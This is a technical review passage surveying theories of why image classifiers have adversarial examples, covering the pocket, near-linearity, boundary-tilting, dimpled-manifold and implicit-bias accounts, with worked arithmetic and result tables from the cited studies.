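Bounding the Lipschitz constant has been more useful for building networks than for explaining them. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and training can then focus on making the logit gaps large. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. The guarantee is only that the network gives the same answer for nearby inputs, not that the answer is correct.

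### Rare under random noise, but not small

The MNIST results undermine the main evidence for pockets, which was that random noise doesn't find the errors. The linear classifier with weak weight decay was about as fragile as the sigmoid networks (a distortion of 0.062 fooled it, against 0.058 and 0.065 for the networks), and random noise of 0.1 did it no harm either. Each of its decision boundaries is flat, with a vast region on the other side, so errors can be close to the data and hard to hit at random without non-linearity. One can object that the linear classifier was much less accurate and that, with extreme weight decay, fooling it took a distortion of 0.14, though at that setting it misclassified a fifth of the test images.

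Noise misses such a large region because very little of it points toward the boundary. A distortion of 0.058 on 784 pixels is an L2 distance of 1.62. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel has a total length of about 2.8, but it spreads over 784 perpendicular directions. Only the part that points straight at the boundary moves the input toward it, and the typical size of that part is 0.1. To cross a flat boundary at a distance of 1.62, it would have to be 16 standard deviations out, which in practice never happens.

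Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the decision boundary is flat or nearly flat, noise in a random direction must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of roughly √d to change the classification, where d is the number of input coordinates. They also showed that if an attacker can use only a random subspace with m dimensions, the smallest successful change grows by a factor of about √(d/m), which is ten when m is 1% of d. They tested this on 1,000 images per network. The measured changes were on average 1.04 times the predicted size for VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and 1.10 times for a small network on CIFAR-10. If the errors were in small isolated pockets, a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions would usually miss them.

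Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described a classifier that fits the comparison with rational numbers exactly. It sorts numbers into positive and negative, and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. It would score perfectly on random tests despite having errors arbitrarily close to every test point. But they could see no mechanism that would lead training to produce such a rule, and an ordinary ReLU network cannot represent it. The network's Lipschitz constant is finite, so any input with a clear gap between its top two logits has a ball around it, perhaps a tiny one, in which the answer doesn't change.

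Experiments also show that adversarial images are not isolated points. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and added random noise to them. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial distortion to move the images entirely out of the wrong class. The regions around the original images were even more stable.

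### Testing whether the regions are islands

Errors could still lie in islands, which are regions larger than a point but cut off from the rest of their class. In the four-unit network, the misclassified interval is an island because correctly classified inputs separate it from the rest of class B. Islands are harder to identify by eye in more dimensions, because regions that look separate in a slice may be connected, just as a cut through a ring doughnut can show two separate discs.

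In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested for islands by looking for paths between pairs of inputs with the same predicted class. They first checked the straight line between the two inputs. If it left the class, they moved its midpoint by the smallest change that restored the label, then did the same to each half until the whole path stayed inside the class. They checked points along the path spaced at about 1/10,000 of the distance between the two inputs.

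One experiment on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, used 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary images, an ordinary image and an adversarial one, and an ordinary image and random noise altered to get the same label. In an adversarial pair, for example, one image might be a real puma and the other a picture of something else altered so that the network classified it as "puma". For every pair, the method found a path between the images that stayed within the class. The paths had about ten intermediate points and were on average 0.01% longer than a straight line. Three other networks gave similar results. The adversarial images were therefore in the same connected region as the ordinary images they were paired with.

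The regions can still have complicated shapes. A random mixture of two images from one class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually did not. The path test checks only sampled points, so it could miss a thin strip of another class between them.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the test from paths to surfaces. They joined four images of one predicted class into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface that never left the class, which would be impossible if the loop went around a hole in the region. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops across six ImageNet classifiers, including recent designs. Training seems to matter, since on CIFAR-100 they filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The smallest hole the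 method could reliably detect was about half a grey level per pixel. A surface can also pass around a small pocket, so these results do not rule out all pockets.

A network with connected class regions is not necessarily robust. Swaminathan and Akgün note that a class region can be large and in one piece while its boundary runs very close to natural images.

### What non-linearity does explain

In the 2018 study, Fawzi and colleagues measured how sharply the decision boundary curves at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small networks. It was clearly curved in a few directions and almost flat in the great majority. The curved directions were largely the same from image to image, so the researchers could collect 200 of them from 100 training images and test them on new images. These 200 directions, out of 3,072, captured 64% of the length of adversarial changes for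 one network and 60% for the other, compared with 25% for random noise. Noise confined to these directions also changed far more labels than noise that avoided them.

The network is therefore most fragile in the directions where its boundary bends most, as one would expect from the non-linear account. But this correlation doesn't show that the bending causes the errors. A network that reacts strongly to certain patterns might have both a steep slope and a curved boundary in the corresponding directions. The finding also shows that the boundary's shape depends on the directions examined. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, shows slices through the boundary near an image that are sharply curved, nearly flat or far from the image, depending on the directions chosen.

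Non-linearity also allows an attack that would not work on a linear classifier. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes a single pattern that, when added to more than 100 photographs, makes an ImageNet classifier give each one a separately chosen wrong label. Adding a pattern to any picture would shift a linear classifier's logits by the same amounts. A pattern that turned a correctly classified cat into "dog" would therefore raise the dog logit relative to the cat logit in every picture, so it could not also turn a correctly classified dog into "cat". The attack can work on a real network because the network's response to a pattern depends on the picture it is added to.

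From this result, *Multi-attacks* estimates that the number of distinct high-confidence regions around each image has at least a hundred digits. The estimate comes from what the paper calls a simple toy theory. It doesn't conflict with the path experiments, because a single connected region can pass close to the same image many times, just as a slice through a tangled rope shows many separate discs. The best-supported claim of the pocket account is that a network can be right at an image and wrong at a great many points very close to it. The evidence is against those points being isolated from the rest of their class, and the linear classifier shows that errors so close to the data do not require non-linearity.

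## The view that networks are too nearly linear in many dimensions

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear classifiers, which are fragile when they add up a great many inputs. On this view, the fragile linear classifiers in the MNIST experiments are the simplest case of the problem. The proposal is nearly the opposite of the pocket account, which Christian Szegedy had co-written a year earlier.

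### Many small changes add up

A linear score has the form s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Suppose an attacker may change each of the n inputs by at most ε. Raising an input by ε where its weight w is positive, and lowering it by ε where w is negative, adds ε|w| to the score in both cases. The total shift is therefore

ε|w₁| + … + ε|wₙ| = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. No other change of L-infinity size ε moves the score further.

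ImageNet classifiers commonly take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 150,528. Let m be 0.01 and ε be 0.007, a little under two grey levels out of 255. The matched change then shifts the score s by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 = 10.5. If s is the logit of class B minus the logit of class A and starts at −5, this raises the probability of B from 0.7% to 99.6%.

If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. When all the weights have size m, the typical shift is εm√n = 0.007 × 0.01 × 388 = 0.03, and the probability of B stays at 0.7%. A change whose signs match the weights has the same size in both L-infinity and L2 distance, but its shift is 388 times as large. This ratio is √n, the factor that Fawzi and colleagues later proved for flat boundaries.

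Goodfellow and colleagues also argue that a classifier should ignore such changes, because a camera that stores 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. They compare the effect to steganography, the hiding of a message inside an ordinary picture, except that here the hiding is accidental. The classifier responds to whatever pattern lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the picture are much stronger.

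Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. ReLU is linear on each side of zero. Units in a maxout network output the largest of several weighted sums. Even networks with S-shaped activation functions work best when most units stay in the middle of the S, which is nearly straight. However, a ReLU network is exactly linear only within each of its linear regions, and a perturbation of 0.007 on every pixel has an L2 length of 2.7, which may move the input across many regions. The argument applies to deep networks only if the slopes stay roughly the same along the way.

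### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into an attack. Backpropagation can compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel as easily as with respect to each weight. The fast gradient sign method does this once, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss at x)

For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the matched change derived above, and no other change of the same L-infinity size does more damage. For a deep network, it relies on the slopes at x still holding at x′, which they may not. If the function bent sharply near x, a single measurement at x would be a poor guide. The earlier search by Szegedy and colleagues needed many steps for each picture.

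In the best-known example, a perturbation with ε = 0.007 changed the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda. This ε is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels. The table gives the results on whole test sets.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error after the attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax (linear) | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
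| Maxout network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

They also trained logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, to tell 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong and 99% of the altered ones, again at ε = 0.25.

A change of a quarter of the pixel range is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is acceptable for MNIST because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank, so a classifier should tolerate shifts of up to half the range. They also note that people can read the altered digits without trouble. This is a reasonable defense for MNIST, but because the changes are visible, these figures are weak evidence about the invisible perturbations that fool ImageNet classifiers.

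For contrast, the last row of the table shows a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a high score only near a stored template. The score fades with distance in every direction. The network misclassified more than half the digits under attack, but its confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. So a strongly non-linear model can at least have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. However, RBF units don't recognise a digit that has moved or changed shape much. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks of this type and found that all those non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error even on their training data. They concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb.

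### Why different networks make the same mistakes

The linear account would explain why images altered to fool one network often fool another. Any perturbation that lines up well enough with a network's slopes will fool it if the perturbation is large enough. Two networks trained on the same task should have similar slopes, and so share many adversarial examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of one digit along the direction given by their method, increasing ε as they went. The logits changed in long, nearly straight stretches, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. In another test, they averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts. If each network made its own errors, averaging should have removed most of them. An attack on the whole group still caused 91.1% error, and an attack computed from one member caused 87.9%.

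Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they altered digits so that a deep maxout network misclassified them, then tested the shallow softmax classifier and the RBF network on the same digits. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The difference supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is still far more than the one in nine expected from random choice among wrong digits. Part of the agreement may come from the digits themselves, since almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

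### The weights and the score also depend on n

Doubling the number of pixels doubles the shift εmn only if the average weight m stays the same, and usually it doesn't. Networks start training from random weights, and the standard recipe makes the weights into a unit with n inputs shrink like 1/√n, which keeps the unit's output about the same size for any n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that the shift then grows like ε√n. For Gaussian weights with variance 1/n and ε = 0.007, the shift is about 0.3 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 2.2 for an ImageNet picture, which has 49 times as many inputs. The paper proves that the √n growth holds at the start of training for ReLU networks of almost any layout, including convolutional ones.

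To see whether it still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was the same at every size, but the summed slopes of the loss grew in proportion to √n, and the larger networks were easier to fool.

Copying pixels adds no information and need not make a classifier more fragile. If every pixel becomes four identical pixels, dividing the weights by four keeps the scores and the sensitivity the same. Ordinary training did not produce such weights, though strong adversarial training largely removed the dependence on image size. The added fragility in this experiment therefore came from the training and its random starting weights, and only indirectly from the number of dimensions.

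Tanay and Griffin objected instead that the score itself may grow with n as fast as the shift does. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of test digits required changing the images by an L2 distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.16 and 0.155, so a 51-fold increase in dimension made almost no difference to the change needed per pixel.

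The two experiments are compatible. In the support vector machine, the weights formed a smooth template, roughly the average 3 minus the average 7. A digit that matches the template gets a score that grows with the number of pixels, and so does the attacker's shift. When the weights look random relative to the picture, the score stays small while the shift keeps growing. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the ratio of the shift to the score, and εmn gives only the shift.

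### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The pictures are greyscale and measure 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 pictures of each class, and it classified new pictures perfectly. Its weights were near 0 across the left half and near 1 across the right.

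A black right half therefore scores about 0, a white one scores about 5,000, and the boundary is at 2,500. Changing every pixel by 0.007 in the matched direction shifts the score by 35. This is over three times the shift that changed the answer in the ImageNet example, but here it doesn't change the answer. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and then people can't tell which class the image belongs to either. Changing it further produces an image that does belong to the other class.

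So a linear classifier with thousands of inputs need not be fragile. The problem is artificial, as Tanay and Griffin admit, but it shows that linear behaviour in many dimensions is not sufficient for adversarial examples. They add that the linear account can't predict which real problems will have them. The perturbations that fool logistic regression on 3s and 7s are visible and look roughly like one digit subtracted from the other, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like fine-grained noise. Tanay and Griffin instead explain adversarial examples by how close the boundary lies to the data.

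Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, worked out exactly what else a linear classifier needs in order to be fragile. They suppose that the true class depends on a linear score with weights w*, and that training has produced weights ŵ. An attack counts only if it changes the classifier's answer and leaves the true score exactly as it was. For an input x and changes of L2 size up to ε, such an attack exists precisely when

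ε × (length of ŵ⊥) ≥ |ŵ · x|

where ŵ⊥ is the part of the learned weights at right angles to the true ones. If the learned and true weights point the same way, as they very nearly do in the half-black, half-white problem, ŵ⊥ is zero and no attack exists.

In many dimensions, even a small misalignment between the learned and true weights can make a linear classifier fragile. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, n is 150,528, and the learned weights have a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, with the remainder random. The formula that Vilucchio and colleagues derive then implies that 95% of inputs can be attacked with a change no larger than 3.6% of the typical input length. However, Gaussian data of this kind have no gap between the classes, so most inputs already lie close to the true boundary. The black and white pictures lie very far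 from their true boundary, and a little leftover weight on the noisy half would do no harm. A linear classifier is fragile when its weights on irrelevant directions add up to more than its score on the input. This can easily happen in many dimensions, but whether it does depends on the data and the training.

### Networks with random weights

Several theorems show that networks with random weights are fragile for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. They apply to networks whose weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution and that have a single output f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class. An untrained network has not learned correct answers, so an "adversarial example" here means an input close to x for which the output has the opposite sign.

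A linear function shows the main idea. If its input has d coordinates of size about 1 and its weights are random with variance 1/d, its output is typically about 1, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The gradient, the vector of slopes, is the weight vector, and its length is also about 1. The input's length is √d, so the gradient's length times the input's length is about √d, far more than the output. Moving the input a distance of about 1 along the gradient is enough to bring the output to zero. That distance is a fraction 1/√d of the input's length, or 0.26% for an ImageNet picture.

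For a deep network, one must also show that the gradient barely changes over such a short distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) has the neatest version of this argument. It shows that, with high probability, the output at x is at most some constant a, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x. The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 everywhere within that distance. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign.

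Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this type for L2 distance. It applies to fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any given input x, with length ‖x‖, nearly all choices of weights give a network whose output changes sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that a move this small turns off very few of the clearly active units, so the gradient stays large. The result holds for any source of data, including one for which a robust classifier exists, so the fragility comes from the network.

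The requirement of narrowing layers was unrealistic. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri replaced it with a much weaker one, requiring only that each layer's width be at most a fixed power of any other layer's width. They also showed that a single step along the gradient is enough to change the sign of the output. The depth must still be fixed, and the distance within which a sign change is guaranteed grows quickly with depth. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because they proved that a random network with at least d³ layers (and suitable widths) gives nearly the same output for every input of a given length, so there are no sign changes to find.

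Convolutional networks took longer to analyze because they reuse the same weights across the picture, so the entries of their layers are not independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) showed that they have adversarial examples without any limit on width, but at a larger distance and without a method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel reduced the distance to the order of ‖x‖/√d for inputs whose coordinates are mostly not close to zero, and showed that one gradient step finds an example with a probability of at least 95%. They assume a fixed depth, layers that don't widen too much, and a smooth activation function. The last assumption excludes ReLU, although they expect the result to hold for it too. No theorem of this kind could improve much on that distance, since for a random linear function the nearest sign change is almost always that far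 away.

### From random weights to trained ones

These theorems describe networks that nobody uses, and they also hold only for extremely large networks. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, C = 1 and a largest width of 150,528, this minimum has 259 digits. Proofs of this sort usually use larger constants than necessary, and the effect may well appear at much smaller widths, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

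In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, after scaling every digit to a length of 28, which makes ‖x‖/√d equal to 1. For most of 1,000 digits, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. These distances are on the scale that the theorem predicts for random networks.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to some trained networks. In a very wide network, training can fit the data while barely moving any unit's weights from their random starting values, which theorists call lazy training. Wang and colleagues proved that if the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer stay this close to their starting values, changing the input by a single gradient step of relative size about 1/√d still flips the network's answer,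 whatever the training method. In their experiments, lazily trained networks told 0s from 1s with a test error below 1%, and the perturbation needed to fool them shrank in proportion to 1/√d, as predicted.

The same experiments show that the result is narrow, because networks became robust just outside the region that the theorem covers. Wang and colleagues used adversarial training with a cap on how far each unit's weights could move, and tested the networks at a perturbation of 0.2 on digits scaled to length 1. Under a tight cap, robust accuracy fell to zero. Once the cap rose slightly above 25 divided by the square root of the number of units, the networks resisted every attack. For 1,000 units that is a distance of 0.79, less than 3% of the typical starting length of 28. Telling 0s from 1s is very easy, so the threshold may be much higher on other tasks. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in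 *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, likewise found that lazy training can make robustness worse, because badly scaled random starting weights still affect the trained network.

Random-weight theorems thus describe networks before training. A new network is already fragile in almost every direction its gradient might point, and training on ordinary examples only pushes it to classify those examples correctly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found signs that this leaves the initial fragility in place away from the training data. As training went on, the slopes of the loss shrank at the training pictures but grew at the test pictures, and the gap widened in proportion to √n. They suggest that outside the training points, a network may tend to return to the steep slopes it had before training.

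## The view that training leaves the boundary too close to the data

Some explanations for why training does not repair a network that is fragile before training start from the data. Natural pictures vary in far fewer directions than the input space has, and training tests the mapping only along those directions. In the other directions, the decision boundary can pass very close to the pictures without causing any errors on them.

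Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that just 98 of the 3,072 perpendicular directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 pictures, and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST digits, the numbers are 86 and 153 out of 784. Many researchers go further and assume that natural pictures lie on or near a thin, curved surface in input space, called the data manifold. A change along this surface is called on-manifold, and a change perpendicular to it is called off-manifold.

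### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin, who built the linear classifier without adversarial examples, proposed "boundary tilting" as their own explanation. Two dimensions are enough to show it. Suppose every input of class A is at (−1, 0) and every input of class B is at (1, 0), so that the second coordinate is always zero. A linear classifier computes

z = x₁ + t·x₂

and answers B when z is positive. At the training points z is −1 or 1 whatever t is, so the loss does not depend on t and gradient descent never changes it. But t tilts the boundary. If θ is the angle between the boundary and the vertical, then t = tan θ, and the distance from either class to the boundary is cos θ.

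| Tilt | t | Distance to the boundary | Shortest move from (1, 0) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| 45° | 1 | 0.71 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 80° | 5.7 | 0.17 | (−0.03, −0.17) |
| 89° | 57 | 0.017 | (−0.0003, −0.017) |

At 89° the classes are still 2 apart and accuracy is perfect, but moving an input by just over 0.017 changes the classifier's answer. Almost all of that move is along the axis on which the data do not vary, so it does not make the input look like the other class.

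Real pictures vary a little in every direction, so Tanay and Griffin analysed a case with a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other. In this case, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

Tanay and Griffin measure tilt from the boundary of the nearest centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average is closer to the input. Some tilt away from that boundary can improve accuracy, which makes the added fragility worth accepting. They attribute any further tilt, which brings no benefit, to overfitting. In their experiments with support vector machines, a weak penalty on large weights let the boundary tilt along low-variance directions to fit stray training examples, while a strong penalty moved it back towards the nearest centroid boundary. Their analysis covers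 only linear classifiers and does not establish that deep networks tilt for the same reason.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) applied a similar idea to deep networks in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. For red and blue training points scattered over a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional box, they argue that training produces a decision boundary that nearly coincides with the sheet, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the red and blue patches. In their account, the boundary passes slightly below the red points and slightly above the blue ones, so an attacker can change a point's label by moving it a tiny distance up or down.

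They divide training into two phases. In the "clinging" phase, the boundary moves quickly towards the sheet. Only the points on its wrong side push it, and they all push it towards the sheet, down where it starts above and up where it starts below. In the slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary bends around the individual groups of points. If the logits change steeply in the vertical direction, shallow dimples are enough to get the labels right, so the steep slope makes the network easy to train but also fragile.

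Shamir and colleagues saw both phases in drawings of the boundary when they trained a two-layer network on points along a line in a plane, and on points in a plane within three-dimensional space. Nobody can draw the boundary for real pictures, so they tracked its average distance from CIFAR-10 test pictures while training a 50-layer network. The distance fell rapidly during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than the drawings because the distance was already small before training, as the theorems about random weights would suggest, and because one cannot tell from the distance which way the boundary faces.

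For a more direct test, they used autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and then reconstruct it. Small changes to the code move the reconstruction along the manifold. They attacked the classifier with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while capping the total change. They first let the attack move in any direction, then only along the estimated manifold, and then only perpendicular to it. The first two result columns below give the average change each restricted attack needed, as a multiple of the change the unrestricted attack needed. The last column gives the value from Fawzi and colleagues' rule for an attack restricted to a random subspace with as many dimensions as the manifold.

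| Images | Manifold dimensions | Along the manifold | Perpendicular to it | Random subspace, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 1.01 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

Attacks along the manifold need changes about four to six times larger, but this doesn't support the model by itself, because any attacker restricted to so few directions needs a larger change. The networks were more fragile along the manifold than the rule predicts for equally many random directions on MNIST and ImageNet, and less fragile only on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues also measured the angles of unrestricted perturbations and found the same pattern, with perturbations on MNIST and ImageNet less perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors are. Most successful attacks are off-manifold because nearly all directions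 lead off the manifold.

The estimate of the manifold was also rough. Reconstructed CIFAR-10 pictures differed from the originals by a distance of 7.9 on average, while the unrestricted attack needed a change of only about 0.3.

The appearance of the perturbations is better evidence that the two kinds of direction differ. Along the manifold, the attack on an "8" opened its loops to make a "2", and the attack that turned a plane into a ship coloured the grass blue like the sea. Changes perpendicular to the manifold looked like noise. The model would explain why most adversarial perturbations don't resemble the target class, unlike the visible 3-minus-7 patterns of linear classifiers. Shamir and colleagues left open why a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

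### Weights that training never changes

In the tilting example, t kept its initial value. Melamed and colleagues proved that something similar happens in two-layer ReLU networks. They assume that all the data lie exactly in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused. Only the hidden weights are trained, starting from random values with the usual variance of 1/d.

The argument is short. Each step of gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weights by a multiple of the training inputs. Since those inputs have no component in the unused directions, the weights there keep their random starting values. If k of the m hidden units are on at an input, the slope of the output in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

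√(kℓ / 2md)

For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 pictures that use only 216 dimensions, with half the units on, this is 0.48. An output of 5 would then need an input change of length roughly 10 to reach zero, if the slope stays the same along the way. A typical input has a length of 55 if every coordinate is about 1.

Melamed and colleagues also proved, without that proviso, that a single direction changes the sign of the output for every input in the subspace. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The proof requires ℓ, the number of unused dimensions, to be much larger than the number of hidden units, so with 2,856 unused dimensions it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are on and favour the other class, the change to the input that is guaranteed to work is 47 times the output. For an output of 5, that is more than four times the length of the input.

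Their experiments cover more ordinary networks. They projected MNIST digits onto 32 dimensions, trained a three-layer network on them, and varied the size of the first layer's starting weights. Smaller starting weights made the network harder to fool with unrestricted changes and with changes outside the 32 dimensions, but made almost no difference to attacks inside those dimensions, as expected if the fragility outside comes from starting weights that remain after training.

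Weight decay also shrinks the leftover weights, multiplying them by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay. The MNIST classifier of Shamir and colleagues trained for about 12,000 steps with a step size of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001, which would leave almost 99% of an unused weight. A step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005 over 100,000 steps would leave less than 1%. Leftover weights can therefore explain fragility after weak weight decay, but can hardly explain it after strong decay over many steps.

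### Small weights instead of a distant boundary

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, identified a cause that does not depend on the starting weights. Earlier theorems describe the proportions that the weights approach as they keep growing, in the limit of tiny steps and endless training. They meet the first-order conditions for a solution to this problem:

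make the sum of squared weights as small as possible, subject to an output of at least 1 for the correct class on every training point.

The smallest weights put a linear classifier's boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, but they don't necessarily do so for a network with a hidden layer.

The paper shows the difference with an example of 100 training points in 100 dimensions, where point j has a 10 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. The first 50 points are positive and the last 50 are negative. Each of two networks has one hidden unit per point and outputs the sum of its first 50 units minus the sum of its last 50.

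| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit j | ReLU(0.2xⱼ − 1) | ReLU(0.1xⱼ) |
| Output at a positive training point | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 204 | 101 |
| Output after adding 0.4 to each of the last 50 coordinates | 1 | −1 |

In the robust network, a negative unit stays off until its coordinate exceeds 5, so the added 0.4 has no effect. The fragile network has no such threshold, so each of its 50 negative units contributes −0.04, and together they lower the output by 2. This change has length 2.8, but changing the robust network's classification takes a length of at least 5. With 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, the robust network withstands any change shorter than 50, while 2.8 is still enough to change the fragile network's classification. The fragile network has smaller weights, so it is the better solution to the problem above.

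The general theorem concerns m training points of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If p is the largest overlap (inner product) between two of them, m must be no more than (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). Vardi and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network exists for which any successful change has a length proportional to √d. They also proved that in every network that meets the first-order conditions, one fixed vector flips all the training points, with a length of at most order

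√(d / c²m)

where c is the smaller class's share of the data. For m proportional to d, this is a constant.

The proof relies on each unit's weights then being a weighted sum of training inputs. The fixed vector is proportional to the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones. Subtracting it from a positive input lowers the sum entering every positive unit and raises the sum entering every negative unit. The negative units must be strong enough to give the negative training points an output of −1, so their combined rise can overcome the original output of 1. Since the vector depends only on the training data, it causes errors in every network that such training could produce on those data, which would explain why networks trained on the same examples share errors.

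This theorem covers only the training points, and only when there are fewer of them than input dimensions. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 points, where d is the number of dimensions, and still found that one small vector changed the predicted class of at least 92% of them. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But they assigned the labels at random, so the networks had nothing to learn that would apply to new inputs.

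*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to test inputs. The data form k round clusters, each with one label, whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. With somewhat more than k training examples, two-layer networks that meet the same conditions classify almost all new inputs correctly. Yet a single vector, of length on the order of √(d/(c²k)), can flip the classification of almost all of them, where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. For comparison, a network exists that tolerates changes of length √d/8.

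The intuition comes from a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, divided by d. Its output on a typical input has magnitude about 1, but its gradient has length about √(k/d) because it responds to all k centres at once. Moving the input a distance of about √(d/k) is therefore enough to flip the classification. Near any input, a robust network would respond only to the centre of that input's cluster. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained ReLU networks remain sensitive to all k centres, much like the linear classifier.

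This fragility is avoidable with the same data. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is also accurate, and fooling it takes a change proportional to √d. However, the assumptions are restrictive. For inputs the size of ImageNet pictures, with perpendicular cluster centres, they allow at most 309 clusters if the spread in each coordinate is 1/√d, and fewer than two if the spread is 1.

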